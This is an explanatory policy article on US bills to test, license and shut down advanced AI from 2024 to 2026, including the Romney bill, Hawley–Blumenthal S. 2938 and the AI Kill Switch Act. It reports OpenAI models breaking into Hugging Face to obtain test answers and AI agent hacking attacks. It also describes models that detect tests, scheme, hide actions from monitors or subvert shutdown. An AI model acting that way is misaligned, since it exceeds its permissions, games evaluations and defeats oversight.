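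Manufacturers of medical scanners supported the framework through the imaging division of their trade group, AdvaMed. In *Re: Proposed Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (2024), the division welcomed the focus on frontier models and asked the senators to keep the distinction between those models and the AI already in medical devices. A program that looks for tumors in X-rays, for example, takes far less than 10^26 operations to train and is not a general-purpose system, so it would be exempt on both counts.

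IBM opposed licensing. Its executives wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). They also favored open-source development, because many outside programmers can find flaws that a single company misses. Liability needs no new agency and gives companies a reason to be careful. But it applies only after harm occurs, and no company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a former Pentagon official, argued in the same article that rules written only after concrete harm would almost certainly come too late.

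### What the working group took from it

The Senate AI Working Group published *Driving the U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the roadmap, on May 15, two days before the deadline for comments. The roadmap's main text never mentions the framework. It lists suggestions for the Senate's committees, most prominently at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI innovation.

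Some of the roadmap resembles the framework. The Senate AI Working Group encouraged committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation before a model's release, which was the closest the group came to endorsing licensing. It also supported funding to assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse, and more money for the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing office. Any of this is hard to trace to the framework, since Biden's order had already covered similar ground and the group's own forums had discussed AI risks.

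The group did not adopt the framework's license, compute threshold or oversight bodies. It preferred rules based on a model's capabilities, with proxies only where tests cannot measure those capabilities directly. For the time being, it encouraged companies not to release systems that fail industry standards, but left the decision to them.

The roadmap went further than the framework on two subjects. The group asked committees to consider when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Energy Department does with nuclear weapons data. It also asked them to define AGI, which the framework doesn't mention, and to assess how likely it was and how large its risks would be.

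Roll Call reported that the roadmap "largely sidestepped" the threat AI poses to humanity and mentioned existential risk only once. That slightly understates the roadmap's coverage, because the Senate AI Working Group also asked about the size of the danger in the AGI passage and referred to "potential doomsday scenarios" in its introduction. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, made a more serious complaint in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere*, objecting that a year of listening sessions had produced no draft legislation. In June the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, tried to fill in the details with *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), which called for licensing the most advanced models.

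Romney told Roll Call in June that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year because Congress moves "as slow as molasses", especially before an election.

### The bill of December 2024

On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Republicans had just won the White House and the Senate, and the bill's title stressed competition with other countries. In April, Romney had warned of risks to "national security and our humanity at large". His December statement, which Hassan's office published in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, mentioned only national security. He hoped the bill would be a starting point for "the incoming administration", which may explain the change.

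The sponsors combined two of their earlier options for who would be in charge. The bill proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, under a Senate-confirmed official. The office would coordinate with eight departments and agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, and each would have to lend it at least one employee. The bill authorized $50 million for the office, but Congress would have had to provide the money in a separate spending law.

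The compute threshold stayed at 10^26 operations, and the sponsors added radiological threats to the original four. At least every two years, the Commerce Department would recommend to Congress changes to the definition of a covered model, based on what models could do. That reflected MIRI's preference for measuring abilities, but MIRI had wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly by itself.

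The bill would require owners of the largest data centers, those that can perform 10^20 operations per second, to report the facilities' locations. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to identify their foreign customers and report suspicious ones. The sponsors dropped the framework's proposed requirements to report large purchases and heavy use by any customer, and to notify the government before training a model.

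During training, developers would still have to follow government standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior, and for protecting their models from theft. Before release, they would run an evaluation designed by the new office and send it the results. The sponsors called this a "take-home test".

The test would compare what a person could do with a model's help to a baseline of what they could do without any frontier model. Suppose a biology student with textbooks and a search engine can complete four of the ten steps needed to make a toxin, and seven with the model's help. The three extra steps would count as added risk, and the office would judge whether the developer had done enough to reduce it.

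After receiving a company's notice, the office could review the model and would have 90 days to finish. If it found that the developer had not sufficiently reduced the risk, it could prohibit the release. It would have to explain the decision, and the company could request a second review or appeal to the secretary of commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

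The bill's check was weaker than the framework's license, which would have kept a model off the market until officials approved it. The bill would have let a model go on sale unless officials prohibited it, and would not have required them to review it. The sponsors' summary promised a "presumption of approval". The bill does not use that phrase, but its procedure would have had much the same effect.

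The bill also did not expressly require a company to wait for a review to end. A developer might have given notice and released its model for download the next day, and a prohibition two months later could not have retrieved the copies already downloaded. The Commerce Department could have closed this gap with regulations on timing, which the bill allowed but did not require.

The bill also dropped the licensing tiers. It gave officials the power to prohibit a release but no explicit power to allow a limited one, such as sales to vetted laboratories. Officials who objected only to an open release might therefore have had to block the model entirely and wait for the company to return with a narrower plan.

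The sponsors did not adopt MIRI's main recommendation. The bill would let the office require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Officials could study other dangers and report on them every two years, but they could not stop a model on the grounds that it resisted control. Americans for Responsible Innovation nevertheless presented the bill as a response to existential risk in *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks*. That description fits an engineered pandemic better than an AI system that escapes its makers. The sponsors also moved away from MIRI's position on audits by having companies test their own models, although officials could ask for more material and check the results.

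The medical imaging industry had more reason to worry about the bill than about the framework. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model (adapts it with further training). A scanner company that fine-tuned a general-purpose frontier model to read X-rays and sold the result could have had to run the weapons test. The bill contains no exemption for medical devices.

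### What became of the text

The Center for AI Policy, which had criticized the roadmap, welcomed the bill in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024). It liked the combination of a fixed review deadline and severe penalties, but recognized that the bill had come too late to pass and called it a blueprint for 2025. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists no later action, and the bill lapsed in January 2025.

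No senator appears to have reintroduced the bill in 2025 or 2026. Romney retired when that Congress ended, but the other four sponsors remained in the Senate. To reintroduce it, they would have had to update at least one provision, because the bill gave an advisory role to the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed in 2025, as Axios reported in *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

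Other senators' proposals did bring back the power to block a release. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would bar untested models from the market. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Unlike the 2024 bill, that draft would also override state AI laws.

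## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and other Senate plans to test advanced AI

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed federal licenses for advanced AI in September 2023, seven months before Romney and his colleagues published their framework. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, a bill that would make companies submit their largest models to the Energy Department for testing. A company that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several computer systems, the two senators demanded a vote on the bill.

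### From licenses to tests

In 2023 Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. At their May hearing, Sam Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license AI projects above a certain capability level and could revoke those licenses. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular risky uses. In July, Dario Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out a large biological attack.

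The two senators published a one-page framework on September 8. It would require companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. The body could audit these companies, and license holders would have to test their models before release and report incidents. The framework would also let people sue AI companies for harm and restrict exports of advanced AI to China and other adversaries. At a hearing four days later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing, while Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction.

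Hawley and Blumenthal had already put one part of this plan into a bill. It would have denied AI companies the legal immunity that websites have for what their users post. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz objected.

The 2025 bill would have the government test models first and then ask the energy secretary what permanent rules Congress should adopt. Licensing is among the options, but the bill does not itself create a license. The sponsors presented it mainly as protection for national security, civil liberties and workers. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Josh Hawley's office, Hawley said that AI's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported", and Blumenthal said that companies had rushed unsafe products to market. Neither statement mentioned machines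 escaping control, but the bill does, and according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, so did a memo that their offices gave to reporters.

### The dangers the bill defines

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Energy Department measure how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, scheming, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". It also covers attempts at any of these, so a model's failed attempt to switch off its monitoring would count as an incident.

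Hawley and Blumenthal put loss of control, which the 2024 framework had left out, first on their list. Their bill defines it much more broadly than usual. The term normally means that people cannot reliably correct or stop a system, but under the bill a system needs to fit only one of seven descriptions. Some are serious, such as a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", while others would cover ordinary faults. For example, a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French would meet the definition, because it has behaved "contrary to its instruction".

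The bill uses this loose definition only to guide what testers look for, so the main drawback is that they would have to sort the trivial cases from the dangerous ones themselves. Its looseness would make it a poor model for a later law that punished companies for losing control of a system.

Scheming behavior means acting "to deceive human designers or operators", for example by hiding what the system can do. It matters especially for testing, because a model that detects a test might behave well until it ends.

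The bill defines superintelligence as a system that has all of three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. The system can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad goals, it can "match or exceed" human thinking across most domains, and it may be able to change itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". Most definitions of superintelligence require a system to be better than people, but this one also covers a system that only matches them, if it has the other two characteristics.

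Erosion of labor markets is harder to test for than the other dangers. A tester can ask a model for help with a nerve agent and judge the answer, but no laboratory test will show whether a model will put accountants out of work, because that depends on how many employers buy it and what they do afterward.

### What companies would have to do

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It drops the 2024 framework's further requirement that the system be general-purpose or built for a dangerous field, so it would cover a model of that size that only predicted the weather. It applies to developers who design, produce, own or "substantially modify" such a system for commercial use. The bill does not specify how much modification is substantial, so a hospital company that adapts a frontier model for its own doctors can't be sure whether it must take part.

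A developer's duties can start early, because the definition of "developer" includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". The government could therefore ask about a model while the company is still building it.

Developers would have to join the Energy Department's program and give the department whatever it requested for the program. The bill's examples are a model's code, training data, weights (the numbers it learns in training), the software that runs it, and details of how the company trained and designed it. Someone who has the weights and the software can run the model without the company's permission. The 2024 bill left testing to companies, so the government would normally have seen far less.

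The energy secretary would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up the program. It would offer standardized, classified tests in which attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals would try to get around a model's safeguards. Where feasible, outside experts would carry out their own classified assessments, including blind ones. Each company would receive a formal report on the risks found. The program would also recommend ways to contain dangerous models, and draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. One of those options is "potential nationalization", a government takeover of the technology or the companies.

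No one could release a covered model without meeting these duties. Release includes selling a model, giving outsiders access to it, or posting it for anyone to download, but not using it inside the company.

The press made this ban sound stricter than it is. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model could not go on sale until it met the bill's safety criteria, but the bill has no such criteria. A developer complies by taking part and supplying what the department requests, and the bill doesn't let the secretary stop a model because it did badly. If testers found that a model gave expert help with a bioweapon in nine attempts out of ten, they would tell the company and use the finding in their advice to Congress, but the company could still sell the model. The 2024 bill would have let officials prohibit its release.

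The bill also leaves unclear whether a company could release a model before the tests were finished, because it does not define participation. A company might argue that it was participating as soon as it enrolled and answered the department's requests, which would leave the ban with little effect. The department might reply that participation requires a completed evaluation, and the ban could then last as long as officials took to complete one.

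The fine for breaking these rules is at least $1 million for each day of the violation. In the 2024 bill, $1 million a day was the maximum. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the minimum fine would take most of its daily revenue. A company 20 times larger might pay the minimum rather than comply, but the bill sets no upper limit.

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight. If the program opened 90 days after enactment, the plan could draw on at most 270 days of results. The plan would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements based on those results. It would also outline automatic monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new agency or funding that oversight might need. The secretary would update the plan every year. The program would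 end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

The bill would therefore give the government much more information but very little new authority to act on it. Developers would have to answer requests, but they would not have to report an incident unless asked. If the bill had been law in July 2026, OpenAI would not have had to tell the Energy Department that its models had broken into Hugging Face, unless officials had already requested such reports. The ban on release would not have applied to the test either, because OpenAI was running it internally.

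### The trouble with counting operations

All of these duties depend on the 10^26-operation threshold, and by the end of 2026 some of the most capable models fell below it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), released on December 4 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, showed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that these included models that set new performance records. Kaplan attributed the results to quick improvements in training methods, which let a company get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

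Counting more of the training would not solve the problem. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the low figure already includes both the initial training on huge amounts of text and the later refinement, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were still above the threshold.

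If that guess is right, S. 2938 would make Anthropic join the program because of its largest models, but the company could sell most of its others without testing them. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as MIRI estimated, a developer could match a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations with slightly under 10^26 about 13 months later. The new model would be exempt from testing even though it would be as dangerous as the old one.

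Companies can also use a large model to produce training material for a smaller one, which then gains some of the larger model's abilities. The bill does not specify whether the operations used for the large model count toward the smaller model's total.

The sponsors expected the number to go out of date, so they let the energy secretary propose a new definition. It would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which, like a bill, must pass both chambers and go to the president. Forty-one senators who opposed testing could block the change. This protects small firms from a secretary who might stretch the law to cover them, but a correction could take longer than the eight months in which the number becomes half as effective.

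Lawmakers could choose a lower threshold. A bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October 2026 with a threshold of 10^25 operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, an investor whom Trump had picked as his AI adviser in 2024, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point, because computing keeps getting cheaper and more startups will be able to afford 10^25 operations. But better training methods also allow developers to build a dangerous model with less computing. Over time, any fixed threshold will probably cover more harmless companies and still miss some dangerous models.

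A law could instead use company size to decide whom to regulate. Anthropic published a framework in June 2026 that would let governments block risky models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026), a Chinese account of Amodei's accompanying essay, lists three markers of the companies to regulate: AI revenue above $500 million, AI research spending above $1 billion, and 10^25 operations. Accountants can check revenue and spending, and both measures remain useful as training methods improve. They would miss a small, well-informed team with an efficient method, though such a team would still need a lot of computing to reach the frontier.

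OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure, pretraining loss, in November 2026. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss generally means a more capable model. Pachocki wanted companies to agree on loss limits and not to cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their systems. Loss has an advantage over counting operations because it reflects better methods as well as more computing.

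But loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, Radar Digital reported. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. These comparisons are rough, since the companies measure loss on different text. Kaplan also worried that a limit on loss alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, the second-stage method that rewards a model for reaching goals, which could create its own safety problems.

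Anthropic proposed measuring what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI is done by AI. It has published such figures about itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with data on how it divides its computing power. It plans to give outside evaluators enough access to check them. These measures are much closer to the dangers in S. 2938 than a count of operations is. But a company that cares about its sales or its freedom to do research has a reason to report them favorably, so they are of little use in a law without outside checks.

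Nobody can measure a model's ability before the model exists, either. A law could get around this by using company size to decide who must join the program and test results to decide which models need closer attention. Hawley and Blumenthal could make that change without altering the rest of their bill, because the threshold appears only in the definition of a covered system.

### Bills that leave testing voluntary

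Other senators have tried to expand government testing without requiring companies to take part. Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024 to make the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing office, permanent by law. The TEST AI Act, from New Mexico Democrat Ben Ray Luján, would have NIST, the government's standards agency, set up test facilities with the Energy Department. The VET AI Act, from Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper and West Virginia Republican Shelley Moore Capito, would have NIST write guidelines that companies or their outside auditors could use to check AI systems.

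| Bill | Who tests | Can a developer refuse? | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Energy Department, with outside experts where feasible | No; the fine is at least $1 million a day | A report to the company and advice to Congress |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Commerce Department's AI testing office | Yes | The company decides |
| TEST AI Act | NIST and the Energy Department | Yes | Officials can use the findings to improve tests and standards |
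| VET AI Act | The company or an outside auditor | Yes | The company decides |

The Senate Commerce Committee approved all three voluntary bills on July 31, 2024, but the full Senate did not vote on them, and they lapsed the following January. Luján and Hickenlooper reintroduced their bills in 2025, and senators revived the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2026. S. 2938 went to the same committee on September 29, 2025.

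None of the bills would let officials keep a model off the market for failing a test, so they differ less in how they handle a bad result than their reputations suggest. The important difference is whether a developer can refuse testing. Under the voluntary bills, a company that suspected its model would do badly could decline the test or show the government a different model. The public would then know most about the companies that expected their models to do well.

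Voluntary testing has practical advantages. Companies may speak more freely with an office that cannot fine them, and the government can learn how to test models before making tests compulsory. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require companies to take part while officials were still learning how to test.

### Objections and replies

Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill. The group's president, Brad Carson, argued in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* that if Silicon Valley was right about building machines smarter than people, Congress had to take oversight seriously. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, by contrast, put innovation and removing barriers ahead of safety rules.

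Competition with China has been the main political objection. Two Republicans raised it in September 2026 at a hearing that Hawley chaired (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly warned that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about AI but did not want to "fall behind China". American companies would lose time if they had to wait for tests that Chinese companies could skip.

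The bill's ban applies to any "person" who releases a covered model for use in American commerce, so Chinese developers with American customers would also have to join the program. The ban would be hard to enforce against a developer that had no American office and had posted its model on a foreign website. At the hearing, Hawley argued from product safety, saying that AI agents are "a product" and that a company that makes one recklessly should be responsible when it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank.

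Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He gave senators worried about China a different answer, telling the hearing that requiring American companies to spend less on making AI more capable could also slow China's progress, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. That would hold if Chinese developers depend heavily on American advances. A testing rule is much milder than such a spending requirement and would reduce American companies' lead by less.

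S. 2938 sets no deadline for testing a model, so it is unclear how much time companies would lose. The bill gives officials 90 days to set up the program, whereas the 2024 bill gave them 90 days to finish a review. If a company had to wait for its report, a department with a long queue could delay a harmless model for months. The sponsors could fix this by letting a company release its model if the department had not finished by a certain date, but a fixed date would also give companies a reason to hand over their materials as late as possible.

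Handing model weights to the government creates a security risk, because a spy who copied the files from a government computer would have the model without paying to train it. Classified testing offers some protection, and the Energy Department has guarded nuclear secrets for decades. But the bill sets no rules for storing the weights, no limits on who may see them, and no penalties for officials who leak them. It also brings in outside experts, which adds independent judgment but gives more people access. Officials could reduce the risk by testing a model on the company's own computers, which the bill allows because the department only has to request what it needs.

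The Energy Department would also need people and money. Testing a model for deception or attempts to escape takes different skills from weapons work, and people with those skills can earn far more at AI companies. Unlike the Romney group's bill, S. 2938 authorizes no money. The secretary would suggest additional funding in the plan due after 360 days, when the program should already have been testing models for nine months.

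### The demand for a vote

The bill attracted little public notice for most of a year. In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The senators argued that hacking by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

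The attacks are good evidence for part of that argument, because they showed that AI agents could break into real systems without an outsider directing them and that a leading company's own precautions had failed to prevent it. They are weaker evidence for this bill, which would not have required OpenAI to contain its models better. A government tester might have noticed the danger in advance and recommended a stronger barrier, but OpenAI could have ignored the advice.

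House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

On September 30 Hawley held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He could do so without the leaders' agreement because he chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that deals with disaster management. Much of the hearing concerned the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's two models had been running as hundreds of separate agents, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026), or about 1,000, according to LaCasse. By then companies had disclosed other cases, including attacks on government websites. Hawley said he was unsure whether AI could lead to human extinction, but the cyberattacks alarmed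 him.

He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support for S. 2938. Several witnesses wanted Congress to go further than the bill does:

- Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees while a company builds and uses a model. He also wanted companies to preserve the written reasoning that models produce as they work, so that people can check it. He warned that models are getting better at recognizing tests, which would weaken a program that examined a model only once, just before its release.
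- Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, called for companies to disclose more about their models' abilities and about incidents.
- Kokotajlo wanted outsiders to see companies' incident logs, and to know how much computing power they devote to safety research.

Hobbhahn's and Kokotajlo's proposals would fill some of the gaps in S. 2938. The existing text would let the Energy Department request incident logs, but a standing duty to disclose them would apply even if officials did not know what to ask for. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim of New Jersey, said he saw "a growing understanding" that voluntary commitments would not be enough. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding".

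### Hawley's liability plan

Hawley also used the hearing to promote a second proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to a company, or to a user who sends out an agent to commit a crime. Reports differ on whether the two senators had introduced it by then. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to.

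The plan addresses a difficulty in hacking law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, no person had meant to break in. Ohm suggested changing the main federal hacking law so that victims could sue the companies that build or use an AI agent. He also thought existing consumer protection law and state injury law could cover some cases.

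Krishnan described Hawley as pushing for strict liability, but Hawley's announced plan depends on recklessness, which is harder to prove. If a hospital hired a firm to check its network with an AI agent and the agent deleted the patient records, the hospital would need evidence that the developer knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway to prove recklessness. Under strict liability, it would only have to show that the agent caused the damage. Ohm recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths from AI cyberattacks.

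The testing bill could make the liability plan work better. If an Energy Department report warned a company about a dangerous tendency, the report would be strong evidence that the company knew of the risk. The company would then have a financial reason to act on the report, which S. 2938 by itself does not provide. But lawyers might advise companies to tell the testers as little as possible, so the two laws would have to settle whether victims could use the reports in court.

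AI companies had been lobbying Congress to include in a national AI law an exemption from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. "No, to the antitrust exemption," Hawley told the hearing, and he also opposed letting the companies write the rules. His fellow Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stayed closer to Trump's position, although Ashley Moody of Florida asked the witnesses about incident reporting, one of the duties missing from S. 2938.

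The bill as introduced listed only Hawley and Blumenthal as sponsors, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate. If he and Blumenthal reintroduce the bill, they will have to decide whether to keep a threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach.

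## The 2026 bills requiring a way to shut AI systems down

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, officials could find out that a model was dangerous but could not stop it. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, who had sponsored the House bill on nuclear launches, and Nathaniel Moran, a conservative Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to turn off their models, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it in an emergency. Two months later Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill that would let the companies decide whether to shut a model down. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it.

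Lieu is one of three members of Congress with a computer science degree. His office announced the bill in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), where he argued that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making payments or running transport systems. His August op-ed, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), discusses how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. Lieu found this more worrying because they had acted without malice. He wrote that if he gave his son $4 to buy milk and it cost $5, the boy would come home without milk rather than rob a bank. Lieu does not expect such common sense from an AI agent. When he had one pitch an article to the *Los Angeles Times*, he gave it a new email account because he could not predict what it would do with his real one.

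Moran gave a more general reason. He wanted AI to keep advancing, and he said keeping it under human control was a matter of stewardship that called for "achievable policy".

The sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack in their announcement, but they had a draft before the attack became public. The copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

### What companies would have to do

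The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing, at American cloud prices, to develop. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others, for example as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

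A threshold in dollars has much the same weakness as one in operations. If a chip that performs a quadrillion calculations per second rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than the cut-off in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more operations, while better training methods let developers build a capable model with fewer operations. However, the bill counts the computing used to develop a system, which could include experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run.

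The revenue test may leave a bigger gap. Read literally, it counts only what a company earned from that particular system the year before. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and earned nothing from it in 2025, so the bill could not have covered the model until 2027, even though developers and officials know least about a model when it is new. A court might instead count a company's revenue from all its systems of that size, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by writing that into the bill.

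The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps defend computer networks, could also fix these problems, because the bill would have it update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. CISA would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the national security uses of AI, and how developers make their models' weights available. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would instead require Congress to approve a new definition. Lieu prefers to leave details to agencies. At an event on December 1, he said that Congress should set broad standards because specific requirements might need revisiting as the technology changes (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*).

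CISA would write the detailed rules on shutdown as well, also within 90 days. That is very little time for a federal rule, since agencies normally publish a draft and answer public comments first. The rules would require each company to be able to:

- stop the model from running;
- cut off its users;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS considers risky;
- shut the system down.

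Lieu's office also promised that companies would have to be able to throttle their models, for example by slowing them down or giving them less computing power. The bill's text would only require CISA to consider mandating this, along with ways to disable a single capability or move customers to an earlier version.

The bill doesn't expressly require a company to test its switch. CISA could investigate and demand documents, but it would have to inspect a company only after an emergency order, to verify that the company had obeyed. A technical defect also wouldn't count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. That makes sense for a faulty form, but the exception would also cover a broken shutdown mechanism. A company could discover that its switch didn't work and legally keep selling the model for almost a month, as long as it fixed the switch within the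 30 days.

DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for lacking the required capability and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In either case, it would first have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing.

A company that barely met the revenue test could owe more in fines for a month of noncompliance than its model had made in a year. But a company making $50 million a day from its model would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. DHS could then ask the attorney general to sue, and a court order would probably be harder to ignore than the fine.

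### When the government could order a shutdown

DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognizes four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
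- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gets access to its own weights without permission. But the general definition is much broader than the usual meaning of loss of control, because it can cover systems the company is still able to correct. A shopping assistant that learned to keep customers chatting when its developer wanted it to answer their questions would arguably qualify. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also defines loss of control loosely, but only to guide testers, whereas this definition would determine when the government could turn off a product.

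The secretary of homeland security would act through CISA's director and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so shutting down the shopping assistant would be hard to justify. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would report the incident and its reasons to Congress.

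A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The bill doesn't prevent that court from suspending the order while it hears the case.

Lieu wrote in his op-ed that DHS could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". The bill's text is narrower, because DHS can act only after an incident. This makes little difference for loss of control, since a model hiding something from its monitors counts as an incident even if no one has been hurt. It matters more for misuse. If terrorists used a model to attack a water system, the attack would count as an incident because the developer had not intended it, but only once it had killed 10 people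 or done $100 million in damage. DHS could not step in beforehand, even with evidence that they were about to attack.

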